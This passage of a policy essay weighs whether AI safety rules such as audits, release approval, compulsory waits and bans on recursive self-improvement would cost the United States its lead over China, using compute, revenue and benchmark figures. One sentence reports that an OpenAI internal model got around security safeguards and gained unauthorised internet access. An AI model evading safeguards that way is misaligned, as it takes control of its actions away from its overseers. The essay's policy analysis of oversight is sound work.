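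Alexander used the price of an enormous training run as the denominator. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, says that count includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training. A commenter there points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

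Assuming a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Alexander's $25 million for testing would add a substantial 18% to that and, by his conversion, shorten the country's lead by 26 to 52 days.

It is better to compare the $25 million with total research spending than with the cost of a final training run. The $25 million is a year's budget, which would cover every model a company tested in that year. The final run is also only part of what a model costs, since developers pay for experiments, failed runs, data and salaries too.

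Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). At that rate it would spend about $17.9 billion a year, some of which presumably pays for serving customers. If half goes to research, $25 million is 0.28% of annual research spending, or less than a day of lead.

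The employees' tenfold correction is harder to apply here, because 1% of a $25 billion run is $250 million and 1% of a $75 billion run is $750 million. If they meant sums that large, the floor would take 2.8% to 8.4% of Anthropic's research compute, and the loss would be between four days and nearly four weeks. If they meant 1% of whatever a company spends, the loss stays at two or three days. Four weeks would be a noticeable part of a lead that lasts several months, but the estimate gets that high only if every step uses the assumption that makes the loss largest.

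All these figures may also be too high. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. A company with that much cash can hire auditors without having to train a smaller model. It is short of chips, good researchers and time, so a safety floor reduces the lead mainly when it uses those up.

Existing floors may also seem cheap partly because they cost developers little on the models they don't cover. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, warns that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations may miss capable models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He says relying on this threshold left the Hugging Face incident outside the scope of regulation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers, which it expects to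 affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

### When algorithms do most of the work

Alexander assumed that a model's quality depends mainly on its training compute. Anthropic now attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. That changes how compute converts into time, and the effect differs for costs in money, staff and delay.

When AI progress speeds up, the same amount of compute is worth less lead time, so a given expense reduces a country's lead by less. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports an assessment by METR that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in the autumn of 2026 as a year earlier. If that were true of the whole industry, and tenfold compute were now worth six to twelve months, a 2% cost would reduce the lead by between one and a half and three days. Any fixed conversion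 between money and lead time will soon be out of date. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* had already found that the best score on its index of capabilities rose almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the two years before.

However, losing compute can also reduce the benefit of better algorithms, because many algorithmic improvements help more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers, where one technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. If the benefit grows smoothly between those sizes, each tenfold increase in compute acts like a thirteenfold increase. A developer that loses 2% of its compute then loses the equivalent of about 2.2%, so the correction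 is very small.

If a safety floor takes a fixed percentage of a country's training compute, the country falls a few days behind where it would have been and stays that far behind. The delay from lost research time can keep growing. If a floor took 2% of researchers' time and algorithms improved 2% more slowly as a result, the country would fall about a week further behind every year.

That is close to a worst case. A laboratory that loses 2% of its researchers' hours probably loses less than 2% of its discoveries, because the people who write safety policies are mostly not the ones who would have invented new algorithms. Still, a legislator who wants to keep the cost of a floor low should worry more about whose time the rule takes up than about what the testers charge.

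Delay is simpler to convert into lost time, because a day of stalled research sets the country back a day, whatever compute is worth. Research now progresses more in a day than it did a year ago, so the same delay leaves a larger gap in capability.

### Delay and disclosure

Most of the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act need not stop research. A company can publish a safety policy, or refrain from punishing a whistleblower, while its training runs continue. Testing might hold up a release, but the researchers can keep working. Lifland found that a six-week delay to one large training run set progress back by only two or three days, which shows how much it matters that research can continue.

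Releasing a model late loses the company sales. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, by Mowshowitz's account, or about $183 million a day. Suppose a new model would raise that by 5%, and testing delays it by a week. The company would lose about $64 million in revenue, two and a half times Alexander's whole budget for testing. So it makes sense that the people he spoke to mentioned delay, and that a company might complain loudly about a rule that barely affects its country's lead. The country loses a week of lead only if the company would have used the model that week to help build the next one.

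Alexander's arithmetic leaves out the risk of disclosure, which arises because outside auditors have to see information that would be useful to a rival. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If such material reached a Chinese competitor, a floor could reduce the country's lead more through leaks than through spending.

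METR's arrangement limits that danger. Anthropic could remove secrets, and METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the removed material. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust. A law could similarly let auditors or regulators see everything while the public sees less, though each extra reader could leak secrets. Some disclosure may be worth the risk anyway. McCandlish concedes that revealing how much compute Anthropic uses hurts it competitively, but thinks the subject has become too important to keep secret.

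### The price of removing an ability

Some floors could require a developer to make a model worse at something dangerous. Nobody can measure that loss in dollars alone. The clearest example comes from China, where a company did this without a law requiring it.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data before the release because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters story, reports that Moonshot also removed such material from its reinforcement learning environments.

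On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the version released to the public solved 81%. The cuts lowered the score by about a tenth and put the model behind an open-weight rival, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% in Moonshot's testing. The filtered model still kept about five-sixths of the improvement over the previous Kimi K3, which scored 33.3%.

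The filtered model, K3.1 Pro, still seems to be good at ordinary programming. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Kimi's developers also report that it scored 61.2% on an internal coding test, up from 55.95% for K3. Because there are no scores here for an unfiltered version, these results don't show how much better one would have done.

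The safety floors imposed little burden, but they also provided little protection. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on new cyber ranges, which are practice networks for attackers, and reported the results in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On three of the ranges, K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026. Neither model completed the hardest range.

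Moonshot could presumably have removed more of its model's ability to exploit software flaws. But a model that can find flaws to exploit can usually find the same flaws to repair, so deeper cuts would probably begin to damage the skills that programmers and defenders pay for. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations check their own software. A legislator can't assume that removing the last tenth of a dangerous ability would harm useful skills only as much as removing the first tenth.

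### What testing rules did to China's industry

China already has compulsory rules for its AI companies, so its experience offers some evidence about how floors affect an industry. Over about four years, the government has built up what *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes as the most extensive and detailed AI regulations in the world. Developers must register models and submit them to testing. Experts from companies, universities and the government write the technical standards.

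China's early AI rules dealt with how AI makes and spreads information online, because the government wanted to protect its existing controls on information. Regulators have since used the same tools to require labels on AI-generated content and set strict rules for companion chatbots, and they have begun to add safeguards for AI agents. According to InternetUA, China also proposed in October 2026 banning exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restricting tools that automatically find software vulnerabilities.

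Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, concludes that China's AI rules "didn't dramatically slow down innovation". The cautious wording is warranted because nobody can observe how the Chinese industry would have developed without the rules. American export controls on chips held it back over the same years, so the effect of the rules is hard to isolate. Regulators also kept changing their system, so a rule that looks severe on paper may have been lenient in practice.

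China's main measures on generative AI, from 2023, apply to services offered to the public and exempt research that a company keeps to itself, so they mostly burden companies that are releasing products. An American law that covered training and internal use would impose a different kind of burden, and China's record provides little evidence about it.

The Chinese case does count heavily against the cruder claim that compulsory registration and testing must cripple an AI industry. Moonshot and DeepSeek grew up under such rules and came within months of the American frontier with far fewer chips, which makes it hard to argue that testing duties alone would lose the United States its lead.

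China's own rules reduce the effect of an American floor on the race, because only the difference between the two countries' burdens affects the lead. If American companies lost 2% of their compute to safety rules and Chinese companies lost 2% to their own, a tenfold American advantage would remain tenfold. If the Chinese burden were 1%, the advantage would fall to about 9.9. Alexander's figure of 9.8 in effect assumes that Chinese developers have no compliance burden. Much of their burden is censorship, which does little for safety but still takes staff and time.

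### Small costs that add up

Opponents of floors can accept these figures and still object that no country adopts just one floor. Alexander considers a case in which ten such rules follow one another and his estimate is wrong by a factor of ten. Ten rules that each add 1% would raise the cost of training by about 10.5% and set the country back 16 to 32 days. Ten rules that each add 10% would multiply the cost by 2.6 and set the country back five to ten months, which is probably its whole lead.

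His answer is that other decisions matter far more, above all whether America sells China its best chips. That is a good argument against people who oppose safety rules but favour chip sales. But it is an incomplete defence of the rules, because a series of small mistakes still does damage even if one large mistake does more. A government could meet the objection better by keeping a running total of what its rules cost. Ten duties that share one set of tests and one report would cost much less than ten that each need their own.

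In the United States, each of the fifty states can write its own safety floor, which makes compliance harder. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act overlap enough that a company can reuse most of its compliance work, but the next state to pass a law may set different requirements.

Small companies have a stronger complaint, because testing has a large and nearly fixed cost. For a company with a research budget of $100 million, Alexander's $25 million would be a quarter of the total, and by his conversion of money into time the company would lose five to ten weeks. For Anthropic, the same sum is a negligible share of the budget. A floor that applied to every company would therefore protect the largest ones from competition, which is one reason people are suspicious when large companies ask for regulation.

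Lawmakers can avoid most of that by exempting small developers, and the bills that Alexander discusses apply to the biggest companies. But training has become so cheap that, at the prices assumed above, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, well within reach of a start-up. A compute threshold that low would cover many small firms unless the law was also limited to large developers, as in Anthropic's proposal.

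Alexander contrasts the safety bills with Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which he describes as a constant burden on small organisations. As he reads it, any business, school, hospital or other institution that makes decisions with AI must assess every year whether its system discriminates, tell the people affected that it uses AI, and give them a way to appeal. Some would respond by never adopting AI. He considers this more dangerous to America's position than anything in SB 53, because he expects China to compete mainly by using AI in factories, drones and public services.

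That distinction between regulating developers and regulating users is probably the most useful part of his essay for someone drafting a floor. A law that binds only developers can still affect users, though. Companies may pass on the cost, and customers may wait longer for a model or find that it refuses more requests. The effect on prices, at least, looks small. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion, so even a cost of $250 million a year would be less than 1% of annual sales at that rate.

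### Do floors grow?

Another worry is that a modest safety floor will lead to demands for stricter rules. Alexander agrees that activists start small and then ask for more. He also accepts that lawmakers might one day consider safety rules strict enough to slow American AI substantially, and that the threat from China would then be a relevant objection.

Anthropic's advice shows how the scope of a rule can widen. When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point, and within about a year it recommended a threshold one-tenth as high. People who opposed SB 53 because its rules would spread to more models can fairly say this has happened, at least in what the company recommends.

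But developers had also learned to build more capable models with less compute, so a fixed threshold would have covered less and less of the danger. Lowering it partly restores the law's original purpose. It would be more worrying if the duties themselves grew, so that a requirement to test became a requirement to wait for permission. Lawmakers would have to make that change deliberately, and opponents could fight it then even if they had not opposed testing.

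A floor may also prevent a stricter law. Governments tend to overreact after disasters, and Alexander suggests that even a small one, such as a faulty AI putting malware into some websites, could do to the AI industry what the attacks of September 11th did to aviation. Suppose such a panic would lead to rules that delay the United States by six months. The expected time saved would offset a floor's six-day delay if the floor made the panic about 3.3 percentage points less likely. Nobody knows whether testing and reporting would reduce the risk that much, but it isn't absurd to hope so.

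### Rules that might speed a country up

Alexander says it is too early to know whether safety rules would slow America down at all relative to China. His best evidence is that safety rules can protect models from theft. If a stolen model would save Chinese developers six months, a safety floor that delayed American developers by six days would need to reduce the chance of theft by only about 3.3 percentage points to make up for the delay.

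He calls SB 53 the strictest existing AI cybersecurity regulation, but it only requires companies to report their precautions. That may shame a careless company into better security, but it won't keep out a capable intelligence service. A floor that set a real security standard would be more likely to protect the lead, but it would also cost more. Safety advocates want chip location checks so that governments can monitor a future international pause, and these checks would also help protect the lead by making it harder to smuggle American chips into China.

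Some supporters of safety rules make the broader claim that people adopt AI faster when they can trust it. A bank won't give an agent access to its accounts if it thinks the agent might do something unexpected with them, and a credible test could reassure the bank sooner than a sales pitch could. This is plausible, especially if the contest with China depends on who puts AI to use. But the test has to measure something the bank cares about. Testing whether a model can help make a pathogen gives the bank almost no information about whether it will move money to the wrong account. A floor that covers only catastrophic risks may therefore increase adoption much less than one that also covers how reliably agents follow instructions.

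## Where a safety floor becomes a limit on pace

Testing and reporting shorten a country's lead by only days because researchers can keep working while their company complies. A rule that makes researchers stop, or sets a standard that nobody knows how to meet, can shorten the lead by months, even if its supporters call it a minimum safety requirement. Safety floors and pace limits therefore lie on a scale, and many proposals from late 2026 fall somewhere in the middle.

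### How to place a rule on the scale

Three questions help show whether a safety floor limits pace. The first is whether meeting the requirement takes time on the critical path, the chain of steps that determines when a project finishes. A day lost on any of these steps delays the whole project by a day. At a frontier developer, the steps are roughly finding better methods, training a model with them, and using the new model to find still better methods. Writing a report for the public isn't one of these steps.

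A safety floor becomes a limit on pace when developers can't meet it with present knowledge. A company can hire guards or run an existing test whenever it likes, but it can't use a method that nobody has invented, so a rule that requires one delays development until somebody invents it.

One sign that a safety floor has become a limit on pace is that its burden grows as models become more capable. An incident report takes about as long to write for a strong model as for a weak one. But a month without the newest model slows a developer only a little if that model just fixes bugs, and a lot if it does most of the research.

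| Rule | Time on the critical path? | Possible with present knowledge? | Does the cost grow with capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety policy | No | Yes | Barely |
| Outside audit | No, if research continues meanwhile | Mostly | Slowly |
| Approval before release | Usually not | For known dangers | Yes, as testing gets harder |
| Approval before training | Yes, until the decision comes | Partly | Yes |
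| Proof of safety | Yes, with no end date | No | Yes |
| Compulsory wait | Yes, for a fixed time | Yes | Yes, as AI does more of the research |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement | Yes, permanently | Yes | Yes, steeply |

The rows are only roughly ordered from mild to strict. For example, a waiting period ends on a known date, while a demand for proof that nobody can supply could last for years.

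### From a published policy to a licence

The mildest rules are already law in California, New York and Illinois, the three states that the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes adding regular risk reports and independent evaluators. The Decoder gives the proposed timetable: a risk report at least every six months, a report on any serious security incident within 15 days, and, within six months of the law taking effect, an evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. A company could meet all these deadlines without interrupting a training run.

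An outside audit also adds no delay as long as the company can keep working during it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. But good auditors may be hard to find. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) points out that a system of private assessors would have to be built from scratch, and that with only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent.

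The supply of testers matters more once a company needs approval before release. The institute thinks such a rule would be effective only if the responsible agency had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Otherwise the agency must either approve models without proper testing or make them wait. If five developers each submitted three models a year and each model took 30 days to test, the agency would have 450 days of work a year. A single team would end the first year 85 days behind, so the next model would wait nearly three months for testing to begin. Two teams could keep up. The same legal duty could therefore cause little delay or a long one, depending on the agency's budget.

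While a model waits for release approval, researchers can still use it inside the company. If the law requires approval before training, they can't, because the model doesn't exist yet. Each day the agency takes to decide then delays development by a day. The agency's job is also harder because nobody can test the model yet, so it must judge from the developer's plans and security and from the behaviour of the previous model.

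Requiring approval before *internal* deployment falls between these two. Once a new model is deployed internally, its developer can start using it to help build the next one, so a law that requires this approval can slow research even if it doesn't restrict training.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay covers most of the scale. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the five principles he wants in federal law, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

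1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed outsiders test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
4. A company with a significantly more capable model waits before using it to improve the next one.
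5. Above certain thresholds of capability, a company can't train or deploy a model unless safety and security have kept up.

Embedded evaluators are a safety floor because they watch research as it happens, so nobody has to stop work for them. According to Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Anthropic has already let in METR, SecureBio and Accenture. Risk assessments are also a floor if staff can write them while preparing a training run. Testing becomes a pace limit when the testers can halt a training run.

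The fifth principle is the hardest to classify as a safety floor or a pace limit. Johnson describes two ways Amodei would slow development: limiting the computing power that goes into AI research, or blocking new models that lack matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the second because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. But that incentive works only if extra effort produces the safeguards.

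Anthropic's conduct shows that more effort can help with some safety problems. The company has paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch people trying to use a model for harm. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others. This work is expensive, but a company can count the remaining problems and assign more people to them.

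No comparable count shows whether a highly capable model will keep doing what its developers intend. Amodei writes that nobody can reduce the risks to precisely zero, so a law that required proof of zero risk would amount to a permanent ban. A law that required the risk to be "very small" might be a floor or a ban, depending on who decided what counted as enough evidence. A limit on research compute would at least have a predictable effect, but a company could comply without making anything safer.

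Anthropic has previously asked for less. Six weeks before the essay, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act then before Congress, and thought it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. The essay's principles are still an outline, and where they fall on the scale will depend on the legal text.

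### What three waits a year add up to

Any developer can comply with the fourth principle by waiting 60 to 90 days, but the wait directly delays its progress. A developer that advances in three big steps a year, each ending in a model strong enough to trigger the rule, would lose 180 to 270 days a year if no other work could proceed during the waits.

The developer would then need 545 to 635 days to take three steps that used to take 365. A rival that kept up the leader's old pace would close the gap as follows:

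| Lead at the start | Share of the lead that three 60-day waits use up | Share that three 90-day waits use up | Time until the rival draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 197% | 296% | 7 to 9 months |
| 6 months | 99% | 148% | 14 to 18 months |
| 12 months | 49% | 74% | 28 to 36 months |

According to Parekh, Amodei thinks the best American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If the lead is six months, this version of the rule would use it up within about a year and a half.

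However, a lot can proceed meanwhile. The company still has its researchers, its chips and its previous model, and the rule stops it only from using the new one to improve the next. If the new model makes research k times as fast as the old one did, then each day of waiting loses 1 − 1/k of a day's progress. Three waits cost roughly this much:

| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old | Three 60-day waits | Three 90-day waits |
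|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 16 days | 25 days |
| 1.26 times | 37 days | 56 days |
| 2 times | 90 days | 135 days |
| 10 times | 162 days | 243 days |

The second row is a reasonable guess for now. If three successive models contributed equally to the doubling of speed that METR found at Anthropic, each made research about 1.26 times as fast. At that rate, the wait would cause a delay of one to two months over three steps. This is similar to Lifland's model, in which the wait delayed the full automation of AI research by two months.

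The delay grows as AI takes over the research, until a 60-day wait sets development back by nearly 60 days. Amodei wants the rule for that situation, to stop AI development from accelerating out of control, so it would slow a country most when he thinks the country most needs it.

The rule's effect also depends on what counts as a significantly more capable model. A developer could improve its models in many small steps and never trigger the wait, so Lifland assumed that the rule covered every incremental improvement. If each trigger brought a full wait, a developer might save up its improvements for one large jump a year and wait only once. That would cut the delay by two-thirds, but large jumps are harder to make safely than small ones.

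Anthropic's voluntary version is much weaker. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making later models more capable, though safety and security work can continue. Three such waits would add at most 42 days a year, and only about nine if each model makes research 1.26 times as fast. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait almost absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought that Amodei wanted to slow from 90 km/h to about 50, and now thinks 85 would be closer. He optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would add 84 days in total.

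The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days to commercial pressure. Anthropic faces the same problem with other American companies that the United States faces with China, because if it waits alone, a competitor may gain the time it gives up. A federal law would solve that problem within the United States by making OpenAI and Google wait too.

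Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model (the long first stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's estimate for a delay of this kind is much smaller, but they may both be right, since customers can get a model six weeks late without research falling six weeks behind. If AI systems did most of the research, a late model would also delay the research it would have done, and the two figures would be closer.

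### Bans, and the people who must stay involved

A ban on recursive self-improvement is near the strict end, but its immediate effect depends on how the term is defined. In Parekh's three-stage account, AI first helps people design experiments and write code, then does most of that work under human supervision, and finally builds its own successor without human involvement. He thinks the industry is in the middle stage. If he is right, banning only the final stage would stop little that companies do today, but extending the ban to the middle stage would halt much of their research.

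A milder rule could have nearly the same effect over time. Suppose a law requires people to review important experiments, and this review takes 10% of the time research takes today. If AI makes everything else twice as fast, research as a whole becomes 1.82 times as fast, so the company loses 9% of the speed it could have had. If AI makes everything else 100 times as fast, research becomes only 9.2 times as fast, and the company loses 91%. The same law, with the same wording, has gone from a safety floor to a strict pace limit because people can't read any faster.

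*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want evolving limits on how far AI intelligence should surpass human intelligence. OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. A limit on capability would hold every developer to the same level while it lasted, so any company that had reached it would have to pause.

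### Where the bills in Congress fall

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, as Hashim and colleagues note. The bills differ much more in their routine duties than in their emergency powers.

The FRONTIER Act is closest to a pure safety floor. The original version of July 2026 required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It also let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, according to an analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version has no binding federal safety standards, so research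 can continue as before unless the government uses its power to block a model.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further. It would require approval before release, with independent organisations doing the checks. The bill belongs in the middle of the scale. How much it slowed the country down would depend on how long companies had to wait for approval and whether they could use the model in the meantime.

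The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, who describe it as a floor, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Much of the draft fits that description, but government evaluators would also test models before internal deployment, and the federal testing agency, CAISI, could make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

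The draft leaves CAISI to choose the numbers. The agency could set a generous bound that might never affect anyone, or a bound of zero, which would be a pause. Congress could therefore pass the bill as a safety floor, and CAISI could later turn it into a pace limit without another vote. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months. At three big steps a year, developers would complete four or five more generations of models before then.

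The proposal at the far end is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026). In November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would still be a pace limit, but it would allow AI to improve through human research.

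### Nineteen days in June

The United States has already tried something like a power to block models. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how the Trump administration spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security, then changed its attitude after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities, in April. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, but it disclaimed any licensing requirement.

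The government soon went beyond voluntary arrangements. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect put this system into law, so the bill may add less delay than it seems. If a law gave the agency clear criteria and a deadline, developers might even prefer it to the present arrangement.

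Economists would call the withdrawal a natural experiment, because nobody had designed the sudden restriction as a test. It did no obvious lasting damage to Anthropic's business. The company earned more revenue in the third quarter, which began on the day the models returned, than in the first half of the year. Losing every sale during the 19-day withdrawal would have cost about $1.7 billion, based on the first half's average of about $90 million a day. The actual loss was probably smaller, because the order covered only two models.

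These figures are little help in judging the effect on competition. Nobody knows how much Anthropic would have earned without the order, or how many customers left and did not return. If they went to OpenAI, the business Anthropic lost stayed in the United States. Even that comparison is difficult, because the government was also restricting OpenAI, another leading American company, at about the same time.

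The effect on America's lead is even harder to judge because it depends on whether Anthropic's researchers could use the withdrawn models in their own work, and on whether Chinese developers learned anything or made money from the gap. Even if all of Anthropic's research had stopped, the loss would have been 19 days of work at one company. A permanent rule could do more harm by causing repeated delays, or less because developers could plan for it. The episode shows that the government can quickly take a leading model off the market and later let it return, and that a company can survive this, but not what a wait of 60 to 90 days after every major model would do.

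### Does the distinction survive?

A sceptic might conclude that the distinction between safety floors and pace limits doesn't hold. Every serious bill gives the government the power to stop models, and a duty of human oversight can become a strict pace limit as AI gets faster. On this view, a country that adopts a safety floor can't be sure it hasn't also adopted a pace limit, so the same doubts about acting alone apply to both.

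A duty to publish a safety policy, report incidents or admit outside evaluators doesn't delay research, however capable the models become. The distinction between a safety floor and a limit on pace holds for most of the rules that states have enacted. It fails mainly for the strictest rules, which require companies to get permission to train models, keep people involved in every step or prove something that nobody knows how to prove.

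Drafting can keep some of the difficult rules closer to a safety floor. Congress could give the agency 30 days to decide on a training run and let the company proceed if it hears nothing. That would cap the delay, but a dangerous run might go ahead because the agency was short of staff. Congress could also require a new vote before CAISI tightened any bound on the growth of capabilities. Neither measure helps when a rule demands proof that doesn't yet exist. The demand would be meaningless if companies could proceed without the proof after a deadline, and with no deadline it would amount to a pause. A country that imposed such a demand alone would face the same question about its rivals as a country that stopped development.

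## Whether China would catch up if the United States slowed

A country that stops developing AI alone loses ground only if its rival continues. How much the United States would lose depends on how far ahead it is now and on whether Chinese developers could maintain their pace without new American models to learn from.

### The lead in late 2026

Several groups have tried to measure the lead in months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight model, he counted back from the day its parameters became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. The research group Epoch AI has its own index of general capability, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the group's separate estimate for cybersecurity. CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks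 on DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking.

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and public American models, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
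| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | 8 months |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models at hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Open-weight and closed models at hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

A reasonable working estimate of the United States' lead over China is six months, though it could be as short as three or as long as eight. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), David Edelman, a former White House adviser on technology, said the lead was three, six or 18 months, depending on whom you ask.

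The gap in compute is much larger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Parrack's estimate was nine to one. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The gap in usable computing power is somewhat smaller because Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries.

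All the estimates in months compare publicly available models. As Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If American companies hold their models back for three months before release and Chinese companies hold theirs back for one, the real gap is two months longer than the public one. If Chinese companies wait longer than American ones, the real gap is shorter than the public one, and outsiders don't know which companies wait longer.

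### Why the estimates differ

Some of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese, but not all of them are. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure, nearly twice as far as Kimi. Anthropic thinks Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models closed. If so, comparisons that use only open-weight models will increasingly overstate the American lead.

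The choice of tests matters more. V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek picked for its own report, but on CAISI's tests it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. On all three mathematics tests, V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison. But it scored only 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, deliberately or not, so private tests are better evidence of general ability. CAISI is part of the US government, one of the two competitors, but it committed to its set of tests in advance and so could not drop the ones that favoured DeepSeek.

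The small percentages in news reports show little about the size of the US lead. Caixin Global (2026) reports a gap of 2.7%, from Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports one of around 3%. When two models score above 95% on a test, the last three points could represent a month of progress or a year. SemiAnalysis allows for changing difficulty by scoring each era's models relative to the best result of that era, but the relative score still has to be converted into months.

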